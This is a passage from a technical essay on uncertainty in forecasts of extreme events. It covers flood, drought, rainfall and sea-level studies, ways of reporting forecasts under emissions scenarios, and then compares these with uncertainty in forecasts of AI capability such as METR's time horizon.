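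The best evidence that the extreme-value fit can contribute more uncertainty than the climate models comes from *Varying sources of uncertainty in risk-relevant hazard projections* (2026). Srikrishnan, Lafferty and colleagues combined three sets of downscaled projections for the contiguous United States, including repeated runs of the same climate model, which let them estimate internal variability separately. They found that parameter uncertainty can often exceed climate-model uncertainty, especially for return periods of 50 years or more. Climate models may still contribute more for some places and variables, but this result contradicts the claim that climate projections are generally the largest source of uncertainty for rare events.

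### Why the rankings differ

The return period explains much of the disagreement. The effect of parameter uncertainty grows rapidly with the return period, but an error in a covariate that moves only the location shifts every return level by the same amount. On the engineer's river, the spread of 0.66 degrees in projected warming shifts each return level by about 100 cubic metres per second. The next table gives approximate standard errors from fitting a GEV, assuming that the true shape is zero and leaving out the slope.

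| Flood | 30-year record | 80-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 70 | 40 |
| 10-year | 135 | 85 |
| 100-year | 395 | 240 |

With thirty years of floods, the fit is the larger source of uncertainty for events rarer than the 5-year flood, and with eighty years, for events rarer than about the 15-year flood. Studies of 10-year and 100-year events can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same river. In the simulation route, the analyst partly chooses the record length, and a fit to thirty simulated years is less certain than one to sixty.

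Each source's measured share of the uncertainty also depends on the variable. Srikrishnan and colleagues found that temperature extremes were more sensitive to the scenario and the climate model, while internal variability was often the largest source of uncertainty for rainfall. *On the uncertainty of long-period return values of extreme daily precipitation* (2024) cites an earlier finding that, for 20-year temperature extremes, sampling error was smaller than the differences between climate models. The tail of the rainfall distribution is harder to estimate where heavy rainfall varies more from year to year. In simulations of the western United States, the standard deviation of rainfall on the wettest day of the year was 27 percent of its mean on the Pacific coast and 55 percent in the desert Southwest. Even with 2,346 simulated years, two common ways of fitting a GEV gave different 100-year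 levels in the Southwest.

A longer lead time usually increases the share of uncertainty that comes from climate projections, because the projections spread apart while the parameter uncertainty from a given record stays the same. The Houston result is an exception, perhaps because of how the hydrologists weighted the climate models. In a covariate model, the slope's contribution also grows with lead time. If the spread in warming grows in proportion to the warming, the covariate's and slope's contributions grow at the same rate, and both increase relative to the tail's.

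Some studies forecast a level and others forecast a change. Calculating a change cancels any error that affects the past and future equally, such as a climate model that is always 20 percent too wet, but it requires two fits instead of one, so chance errors enter twice. An engineer who applies a projected change to today's 100-year flood must also add the uncertainty in today's flood, which the Belgian and Lopez-Cantu studies did not include in their shares.

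Every ranking depends on which sources of uncertainty the study omits. Meresa and colleagues used one scenario, so the scenario's share of the uncertainty in their results is zero. The Belgian study omits parameter uncertainty, and the Lopez-Cantu study omits most of the disagreement between climate models. The largest source in any of these studies is therefore the largest only among those the researchers varied.

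### What the shares mean for a covariate model

The Irish, Norwegian and New Zealand studies used the simulation approach. The rainfall studies did the same without a hydrological model, fitting distributions to simulated rain. None of these studies' uncertainty shares includes the slope of a link between a covariate and the extremes, because the method doesn't require one.

Their estimates of the share of uncertainty due to climate models are probably too high for a forecast that uses a projected covariate, because they include errors in simulating storms. The engineer avoids those errors by linking the extremes to global temperature, and can also fit the tail to eighty observed years instead of thirty simulated ones.

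The same arithmetic gives each source's share of the uncertainty in the engineer's forecast. The inputs are the projected warming since the centre of the record (1.9 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.66), the slope (150, with a standard error of 110) and the tail error from the eighty-year record.

| Source | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected warming | 15% | 8% | 3% |
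| Slope of the link | 67% | 37% | 13% |
| Interaction of warming and slope | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Tail | 11% | 50% | 83% |

The warming is never the largest source of uncertainty. With the better outside estimate of the slope (125, with a standard error of 45), the warming, the slope and the tail each contribute about a third of the variance for the 10-year flood. For the 100-year flood, the tail's share rises to 80 percent because the other sources have shrunk. If records from other rivers also fixed the shape, the tail's share would fall to about 55 percent and the warming would account for a fifth.

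These shares assume that the form of the link is right, and the Houston rainfall suggests how much that assumption can matter. Hydrologists fitted a GEV to Houston's 1986–2020 record, with a location parameter that rises with global temperature. Their estimate of the 100-year rainfall for 2020 was 14 to 25 percent higher than a stationary model's. Extending that link to a warmer climate would raise the estimate further. But in the simulation route's median projection, extreme rainfall was lower in 2021–2050 than in the observed record under all three scenarios. The hydrologists suspect that coarse global models represent tropical cyclones poorly. The spread within either route does not reflect this disagreement about the direction of change.

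Running both routes on the same rivers, first with observed climate and then with simulated climate, can show where such errors arise. Schlef, François and Brown (2021) did this in *Comparing and Advancing Approaches to Long-Term Flood Projection*. With observed climate, any error in the flood estimates must come from the flood model or the flow data. The extra error with simulated climate comes from the climate model.

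## Ways to report a forecast when the covariate is uncertain

The engineer still has to choose a flood to design the bridge for. With the slope and shape fixed at their best estimates, the six warming projections for 2070 can give several figures for that flood, depending on how the engineer handles the spread.

| Way of reporting | 100-year flood (cubic metres per second) |
|---|---|
| One answer per scenario | 2,870 with lower emissions, 3,020 with higher emissions |
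| One answer per level of warming | 2,870 at 2 degrees, 3,020 at 3 degrees, 3,170 at 4 degrees, with no dates |
| Average over the projections | 2,960 |
| Stress test | 3,110 under the warmest projection |

The figures for 2070 differ by at most 240, about the standard error from fitting the tail to eighty years of floods, so the choice of reporting method matters little on this river. It matters more where extremes respond strongly to the covariate, as they do on some coasts.

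### One answer per scenario

*Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (Raillard, Poppeschi and colleagues, 2026) estimates extreme waves at six offshore wind farm sites around France. It uses wave simulations driven by eight climate models under a low-emissions scenario (SSP1-2.6) and a very high-emissions one (SSP5-8.5). These scenarios are Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the successors to the RCPs.

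The yearly risk changes during a wind farm's life, so Raillard and colleagues define a design level for the whole period. This is the wave height that gives a structure the same chance of surviving thirty years (74 percent) as a constant yearly risk of 1 percent would.

At Raillard and colleagues' site in the eastern English Channel, the 100-year wave height, averaged over the climate models, rises from about 6.15 metres for 1985–2014 to 6.75 metres under SSP1-2.6 and 7 metres under SSP5-8.5 by the end of the century. The quarter-metre difference between the scenarios could mislead a designer who saw only these averages, because the models disagree about the effect of emissions. Four of the eight show no long-term change in the yearly return level, and one shows an increase under low emissions and a decrease under high emissions. Another has a large seasonal shift under SSP1-2.6 that no physical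 mechanism explains, although Raillard and colleagues kept it because their focus was the method. When they compare all six sites, they describe a slight decrease at this one, despite the rise in the averages.

Reporting by scenario avoids having to say how likely each scenario is, but someone must still decide how to combine the climate models within each one. The usual choice, an equal-weighted average, hides the models' disagreements. The number of estimates also grows quickly. An earlier set of American rainfall tables, described in NCICS's *Projecting changes in heavy precipitation for infrastructure design*, covers two scenarios and seven future periods, so an engineer who looks up one storm at one location gets fourteen future estimates.

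### One answer per level of warming

Analysts can instead estimate the 100-year rainfall in a world that has warmed by 3 degrees, whenever that happens. This removes the scenario from the calculation, along with much of the disagreement about how fast the climate will warm.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tried this in a Montana pilot for Atlas 15, the planned replacement for its national rainfall tables. The team downscaled each of 16 climate models in two ways (Perica, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2025, *NOAA Atlas 15 Pilot Technical Report*). For each of the 32 results, they fitted GEV distributions and calculated the percentage change in extreme rainfall between 2023 and the time when that model reached a given level of warming. The adjustment factor is the average of these changes. If today's estimate from rain gauges is 100 millimetres and the factor is 10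 percent, the future estimate is 110 millimetres.

*Projected changes in rare extreme precipitation design values in the United States* (Kunkel, Sun and Sun, 2025) gives national average factors for the same two downscaling methods, STAR and LOCA2. The table shows its factors for the 100-year daily rainfall, with 90 percent intervals based on the spread between climate models.

| Global warming | STAR | LOCA2 |
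|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 4.2% (2.4 to 5.9) | 3.0% (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 degrees | 10.2% (6.4 to 13.9) | 7.4% (4.3 to 10.4) |
| 4 degrees | 16.7% (10.7 to 22.7) | 12.0% (7.1 to 17.0) |

The table doesn't give dates for each warming level, and those dates are very uncertain. Under SSP5-8.5 alone, the models in the Montana pilot reach 3 degrees anywhere from 2040 to 2078. In 2060 their warming ranges from a little over 2 degrees to more than 4. With the STAR factors, going from 2 to 4 degrees adds 12.5 percentage points, while the interval at 3 degrees is 7.5 points wide. Using the 3-degree row as a forecast for 2060 would therefore leave out the spread from uncertain warming, which is larger than the spread in the row itself.

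The intervals in the pilot's tables by decade leave out the spread in the models' projected warming. To fill in 2060 under a given scenario, Perica and colleagues take the models' average warming for that decade and interpolate both the estimates and their intervals between the two nearest warming levels.

The method also assumes that rainfall at 3 degrees of warming is the same whether the world gets there in 2040 or 2078. Perica and colleagues defend this by arguing that atmospheric moisture responds quickly to temperature. They acknowledge that the balance between land and ocean warming might depend on the speed of warming, but know of no evidence that it does. The assumption would be wrong for sea level, which would be higher if the world took longer to reach 3 degrees, because oceans and ice sheets take centuries to respond fully.

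Users also need to check the baseline. The Montana factors start from 1.1 degrees of warming, so "3 degrees" means another 1.9 degrees. The factors from Kunkel and colleagues start from 1.3, so it means another 1.7.

It is unclear whether NOAA will publish projections for the whole country. Work on them stopped on July 10, 2025 and resumed about a week later, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025). The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* reports that NOAA confirmed both the historical volume and the projections, but a NOAA presentation by Smith (2025) mentions only one volume in the full release.

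### Droughts in 200 British catchments

British water companies must plan for droughts with a return period of 500 years. In *Evolution of nonstationary hydrological drought characteristics in the UK under warming*, Jha, Barker and colleagues estimated how such droughts would change in 200 catchments at 1.5, 2 and 3 degrees of warming. They counted a river as in drought when its flow fell below the level it normally exceeds 90 percent of the time at that point in the year, and dropped events shorter than 30 days. They then fitted GEV distributions to the droughts' duration, total water shortfall and average daily shortfall, letting the location parameter depend on temperature.

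The total shortfall grows in most catchments, and it grows more for 500-year droughts than for 10-year ones. In autumn and winter, when reservoirs and aquifers normally refill, 500-year droughts become longer while 10-year droughts become shorter. A planner who looked only at common droughts would therefore wrongly expect rare ones to become shorter in those seasons.

For each warming level, Jha and colleagues use the first thirty-year period whose average warming exceeds that level. If the period for 3 degrees would run past 2100, they use the last thirty years of the century, so some of the "3-degree" results come from a slightly cooler climate. They measure warming over the UK relative to 1989–2018, so their 2-degree results describe a warmer world than the Paris Agreement's 2-degree target, which is measured from pre-industrial times.

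The study pools droughts from twelve versions of one climate model, all under RCP8.5, and fits a single distribution to them. A planner can't tell from the fitted distribution whether the versions disagree. With only one climate model and one scenario, the study also can't be used to test whether droughts at a given level of warming depend on how the climate reached that level. A water company that needs ten years to build a reservoir must still use another source to estimate when each warming level will be reached.

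### Averaging over sea level at Esbjerg

Averaging over the covariate gives one answer for each date, taken from the predictive distribution. Thejll and colleagues did this for Esbjerg with 10,000 simulated paths of mean sea level. The paths reflect differences between 33 climate models, as well as uncertainty in the statistical relations that convert global temperature to local sea level and in the slow vertical movement of the land.

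They simulated annual maximum water levels in two ways. In the first, they added together the mean sea level on a given path, a tide at a random point in its cycle, and a storm surge drawn from a GEV distribution. They had fitted this distribution to the largest surge of each year after removing the tide and the slow changes in sea level. Its scale is 41 centimetres, its shape is zero, and its location, in centimetres, is

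$$\mu = 195 + 1.4 \times \text{mean sea level}$$

A centimetre of sea-level rise adds 1.4 centimetres to the typical largest surge, on top of the centimetre of rise itself.

The other method drew hourly surges at random from 106 years of measurements and added them to the simulated sea level and tide. It treated 8,784 of these hourly totals as a year, kept the largest, repeated this 106 times and fitted a GEV distribution to the maxima. This assumes that future surges will be like those of the twentieth century.

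With the fitted surge model, the median 100-year level in 2100 is about 6.5 metres above today's mean sea level, which is 2 metres higher than today's 100-year level. Sea-level rise contributes about 80 centimetres of the increase, larger tides 20 and larger surges 100. With resampled surges, the increase is about 1.05 metres, which would put the 100-year level near 5.6 metres. Both levels are well above the harbour facilities that the port has called "Future-proof", whose height is 4.6 metres.

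The two answers differ by almost a metre because of the link between surges and sea level, but the evidence for that link is modest. Its slope of 1.4 has a standard error of 0.6. Adding the link improves the model's score by 3.5 points, whereas Thejll and colleagues use 6 points as the threshold for significance when choosing between tide models. The forecast also assumes that the link holds for a rise in sea level far larger than any in the record.

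The simulations average over the projected sea level but use the best estimate of the slope. Over a rise of 78 centimetres, a standard error of 0.6 in the slope makes the surges uncertain by about 47 centimetres. The projected sea level has a standard deviation of roughly 12 centimetres, which becomes about 30 centimetres in the 100-year level once tides and surges respond. So even on a coast, the covariate contributes less uncertainty than the slope when the analyst has to estimate the slope from a record. The projected rise would contribute more uncertainty if the projections included accelerated melting of land ice or scenarios other than RCP8.5.

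The average of 6.5 metres also doesn't show how much the 100-year level depends on sea-level rise. The same model would give a level of about 6 metres if the sea rose by 59 centimetres, the low end of the projections, and about 7 metres if it rose by 97 centimetres, the high end. The published ranges don't separate these cases. In the fitted-surge method, Thejll and colleagues estimated the range from groups of 101 simulated maxima, each from a different sea-level path. If the paths were in random order, every group contained a similar mix of high and low seas, and the groups differed mainly by chance. In the resampling method, even a single simulated year mixes hours from thousands of paths, although a real year has only one mean sea level.

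### When one average hides two answers

Suppose the engineer is responsible for two more bridges, each with an average flood risk of 2 percent a year if the two emission scenarios are equally likely.

| Yearly chance of flooding | Bridge A | Bridge B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower emissions | 2% | 0.2% |
| Higher emissions | 2% | 3.8% |
| Average, equal weights | 2% | 2% |
| Average, 20 percent weight on higher emissions | 2% | 0.9% |

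Over fifty years, bridge A should flood about once under either scenario. Bridge B should flood about twice with higher emissions and probably not at all with lower ones. Raising B now would waste money if emissions turn out lower, but B would badly need it if they turn out higher. It may be better to give B foundations strong enough for a taller deck and wait to see what happens to emissions. Waiting wouldn't help with A, because learning the path of emissions wouldn't change its forecast. If the weights are right, the average of 2 percent is a correct forecast for both bridges, but it gives no reason to treat them differently. It also does not show that changing the weights can cut B's forecast by more than half while leaving A's the same.

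### Stress tests and safety factors

An engineer can avoid weighting the possible futures by looking for a design that works in all of them. Sharma and colleagues did this for storm drains in Ellicott City, Maryland; Boulder, Colorado; and Los Angeles. They started with the pipe diameter from standard design guidance, then varied the statistical model of rainfall, the climate projection, the amount of runoff from the ground and the lifetime of the pipe. For each case, they calculated the chance that the pipe would never flood during its lifetime.

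The pipe diameter had to be 1.4 to 1.7 times the standard diameter, depending on the city, to meet the 100-year standard in every case Sharma and colleagues considered. A 500-year standard required factors of 2.0 to 2.3. By the usual engineering formula, the capacity of a full pipe grows with its diameter to the power 8/3, so a factor of 1.4 gives about 2.5 times the capacity and a factor of 1.7 about four times. Sharma and colleagues note that the extra cost is sizable.

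A stress test uses probabilities for the rainfall in any one year, but not for questions on which experts disagree, such as which climate projection to use. Its result depends heavily on which cases the analyst includes, because the worst one sets the design. Sharma and colleagues used a small set of climate models and caution that it probably misses part of the range. Their regional climate model runs, for example, all follow RCP8.5. The safety factors may therefore be too small for a climate outside that set, or needlessly expensive if emissions turn out low, and the method can't show how likely either is.

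### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Averaging over scenarios requires giving each one a weight. The case against this is that nobody can check the weights, because the world will follow only one emissions path. That path also depends on political choices, some of which people may make in response to the forecasts. Sharma and colleagues use the term deep uncertainty for situations like this, in which experts or decision-makers can't agree on a probability distribution. An average would then make one group's opinion look like a measurement.

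Opinions about scenarios also change. In 2019, Thejll and colleagues chose RCP8.5 partly because emissions seemed close to it. By 2025, Perica and colleagues described its successor, SSP5-8.5, as a very high scenario that excludes efforts to cut emissions. An average that used scenario weights chosen in 2019 could look badly out of date a few years later, but separate forecasts for each scenario would still be usable.

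The case for assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios is that somebody has to choose a design. ASCE's *Committee on Adaptation to a Changing Climate Online Community* (2024) explains that the planned Atlas 15 projections would give the engineer a range of rainfall amounts instead of a single number. The engineer must then pick a value from the range, usually with less knowledge of emissions than the people who produced it. Two engineers could use the same table to build very different drains without either stating a view on emissions. Using only RCP8.5 in a study is also a choice, since it gives every other scenario zero weight.

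Analysts who refuse to weight emissions scenarios often average over climate models, which also requires weights that nobody can fully verify. How much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide is a physical question that past warming helps to answer, while future emissions depend much more on decisions that people have yet to make. This is a reason to be less confident in scenario weights, but a designer can allow for that by trying several sets of them.

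If a forecast is reported by level of warming, a user can change the weights on those levels without repeating the rainfall or flood calculations. The user has to average probabilities across the levels, so the table must give the probability of exceeding a fixed size at each one. Most tables instead give the size of the 100-year event.

The engineer can also work out which weights would change the decision. Suppose raising bridge B costs 2 million euros and would prevent 5 million euros of damage with higher emissions, but only 0.5 million with lower ones. If $p$ is the probability of higher emissions, raising the bridge pays on average when

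$$5p + 0.5(1-p) > 2$$

which means when $p$ is above one third. People who think the probability is 50 percent and people who think it is 80 percent can then agree to raise the bridge. Those who put it at 20 percent would leave the bridge as it is, and the dispute is only about whether the probability is above or below one third.

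## How uncertain forecasts of AI capability are

A model that ties severe AI incidents to AI capability needs a forecast of capability, just as the engineer's flood model needs a temperature for 2070. Capability is the projected covariate, and its forecast can be wrong for much the same reasons as a climate projection. The index may measure capability badly, its trend may change, the forces behind the trend may strengthen or weaken, and companies or governments may decide to speed up or slow development.

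### The time horizon

The best-known candidate for the index is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. An AI model then attempts each task several times. For each model, METR fits a curve to the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

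$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The probability of success is one half when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed 80 percent of the time on half-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. It does not mean that the model can do any job that takes a person two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly technical, and a computer can score them. The people who set the times were new to each project, so an experienced employee would probably have been faster.

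In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by 20 months gives about 7 hours in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, roughly four times the projected figure, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

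The change in tasks limits this comparison. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The same model may have different horizons on the two sets. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks, so the old set could not have confirmed a 27-hour horizon.

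An earlier, smaller change of tasks substantially altered the estimates. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The gap between them grew from 4.0 to 5.9 doublings, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

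### Extrapolating two years ahead

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold in two years (3.4 doublings), while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold (6.7 doublings). If the horizon starts at 27 hours, it reaches about 290 hours (seven working weeks) by late 2028 on the slower trend and about 2,700 hours (more than a year of full-time work) on the faster one.

The size of this spread relative to the average change depends on the units. If the two rates are equally likely, the forecast change averages 5 doublings with a standard deviation of 1.6, or 32 percent of the average. That is close to the 35 percent for the engineer's projected warming, and it would be lower if the change were measured from the centre of a past record, as the warming is. In hours, the standard deviation is 82 percent of the average change. The earlier rule for whether the covariate or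 the slope contributes more uncertainty compares percentages like these, so its result can depend on whether the link uses hours or doublings.

METR's confidence intervals show that the measurements are uncertain. On the January 2026 tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, or 4.5 to 6.8 doublings in two years. The horizon of a single model is even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

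The table gives the width of each range in doublings so that the uncertainties can be compared. The last row shows the range if the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and then either lengthens or shortens by 10 percent with each doubling.

| Source of spread | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon of one model (Opus 4.6) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| METR's interval for the doubling time | 0.6 | 2.3 |
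| Doubling every 7 months or every 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Doublings that get slower or faster | 0.1 | 5.1 |

The first two rows are confidence intervals, while the others are gaps between two assumptions, so the widths are only roughly comparable. But the pattern resembles the one Hawkins and Sutton found for climate. Measurement error is the largest source of uncertainty at first and stays the same size, while uncertainty about growth increases with lead time.

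The last row grows fastest because small changes in pace compound. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, two years allow 10.4 doublings. The shrinking intervals add up to only 36 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. No real index can become infinite, so the assumption must fail at some point, but the formula can't be used to predict when. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves in March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted best. It also considered a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Because the early part looks exponential, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

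A constant error in the level matters less than the first row suggests. Suppose the link is $\mu = a + b\log_2 H$ and METR's method makes every horizon $H$ twice as long as it should be. Then $\log_2 H$ is always too high by one, and a lower intercept $a$ corrects for it. Van Dusen and colleagues could use badly biased river flows in their flood models for a similar reason.

Most of the evidence suggests that growth rates are more reliable than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to different tasks and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times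 METR's figure, but its doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) is close to METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months). An intercept cannot correct an error that grows with capability, or one that appears when METR replaces its tasks.

### Disputes over what to measure

Some of the doubts about the time horizon come from METR itself. In a March note, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Using only the tasks that METR had kept private lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The choice of tasks mattered most, often changing the estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

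A strictly better model can get a worse score, as an example in the note shows. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. When METR changed the model's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve could drop more steeply on hard ones.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not add the same amount of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If incidents depend on the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, a relationship between time horizon and incidents that was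 fitted while horizons were rising from 2 to 30 minutes would underestimate the effect of later doublings.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. This is a serious problem for judging whether progress is accelerating, but less serious for a tail model, which can use any index that keeps a stable relation to incidents. Without equal units, though, there is little reason to expect that relation to be linear, or to stay linear beyond the observed data.

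One way to depend less on a single set of tasks is to combine many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. They assumed that model $m$ gets the following score on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if those two have no benchmark in common.

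On this index, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues translate this into a doubling of the time horizon about every 5 months, though their conversion formula gives about 4. They fitted the formula to METR's horizons, so its rough agreement with METR is not independent confirmation. They extrapolate to a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

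Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI, where several of them work, maintains a rescaled version of the index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on that version and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A forecaster would have to choose between the general index and one for the skills most relevant to the incidents, and the two could grow at different rates.

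OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing models by their pretraining loss instead of by their performance on tasks (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Unlike a test with a fixed number of questions, loss has no point at which models have answered everything.

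Kaplan (2026), responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it can miss differences in capability. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of the article, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, and OpenAI's o3 scored 149 while GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss, scored 137. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends in loss across companies but not levels.

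Test scores may also be weak evidence of performance in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80 percent success, extrapolated from METR's data, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would be harmless in a tail model, for the same reason that a constant error in the level is. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the extrapolated growth rate would be wrong too.

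### What drives the trend

Extending the trend assumes that its causes will continue, just as a flood model with the calendar year as its covariate does. The trend has already changed at least once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October of that year. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. A line fitted to the earlier data would not have predicted it. The new rate may not last either, if part of it came from a one-time shift in methods.

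A forecaster could try to predict the drivers of capability instead. Computing power looks like the easiest to predict, because data centres take years to plan and build. But Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains, and there is no published schedule for improvements in algorithms.

AI now contributes to its own progress, which makes the forecast harder still. METR studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed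 that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

If the same multiples applied to a seven-month doubling time, two years would allow 4.5 doublings at 1.3 times the historical rate, 6.9 at twice the rate and 10.3 at three times. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 20 in the first case and more than 1,000 in the last. These figures are for a constant speed-up, which is unlikely if better AI keeps making research faster.

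### Scenarios of AI progress

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, in which AI rapidly automates its own development. It shares some authors with the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimate puts the real speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the time horizons implied by the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Progress is therefore ahead of the scenario on one measure and far behind it on another, so anyone giving the scenario a probability would first have to choose which measure to use.

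Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI capable of replacing a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Like an emissions scenario, that condition sets aside a political choice instead of forecasting it. The choice is still open, and Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that its figures would probably shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

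Even a short pause in progress would greatly lower the covariate. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, six months without progress would remove 1.7 doublings and leave the horizon at less than a third of its projected value. To put a single distribution on capability in 2028, a forecaster must therefore judge how likely such a pause is, without any record of past pauses to base that judgment on.

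### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance of more than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

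METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median and about a quarter of the revised guess, but this doesn't show that the first forecast was better. METR took the new measurement on different tasks, while Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like the old ones and doubted that METR could still measure it by the end of the year. Changing an index in this way makes earlier forecasts of it hard to score.

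Forecasts have overestimated progress too. ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen fairly strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published forecasts from a detailed model of AI progress. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. They then concluded from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much. This suggests that their distribution was too narrow, although METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the true factor may be well below 1.7.

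These cases are too few to show whether capability forecasters are generally overconfident. Jewson and colleagues test whether events happen as often as predicted, which requires many separate outcomes. Forecasts of AI capability mostly concern the same few indices over the same few years, so a single surprise can make all of them wrong.

### How climate projections differ

No known law predicts an AI system's time horizon from computing power and research effort, so most capability forecasts extend a curve. The spread between them largely reflects which curve each forecaster chose and where it starts. Climate forecasters can start from physics, so the disagreements between their models give at least some indication of how the climate might respond, even though the models share code and errors.

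Forecasts of AI capability also rest on much less data than forecasts of global temperature. Scientists compare today's global temperature with measurements from 1850 onwards. METR's trend since 2023 on its January 2026 tasks is based on 14 models, 11 of which were the best available when they came out. The longer trend back to 2019 needs time horizons that METR measured on its older tasks.

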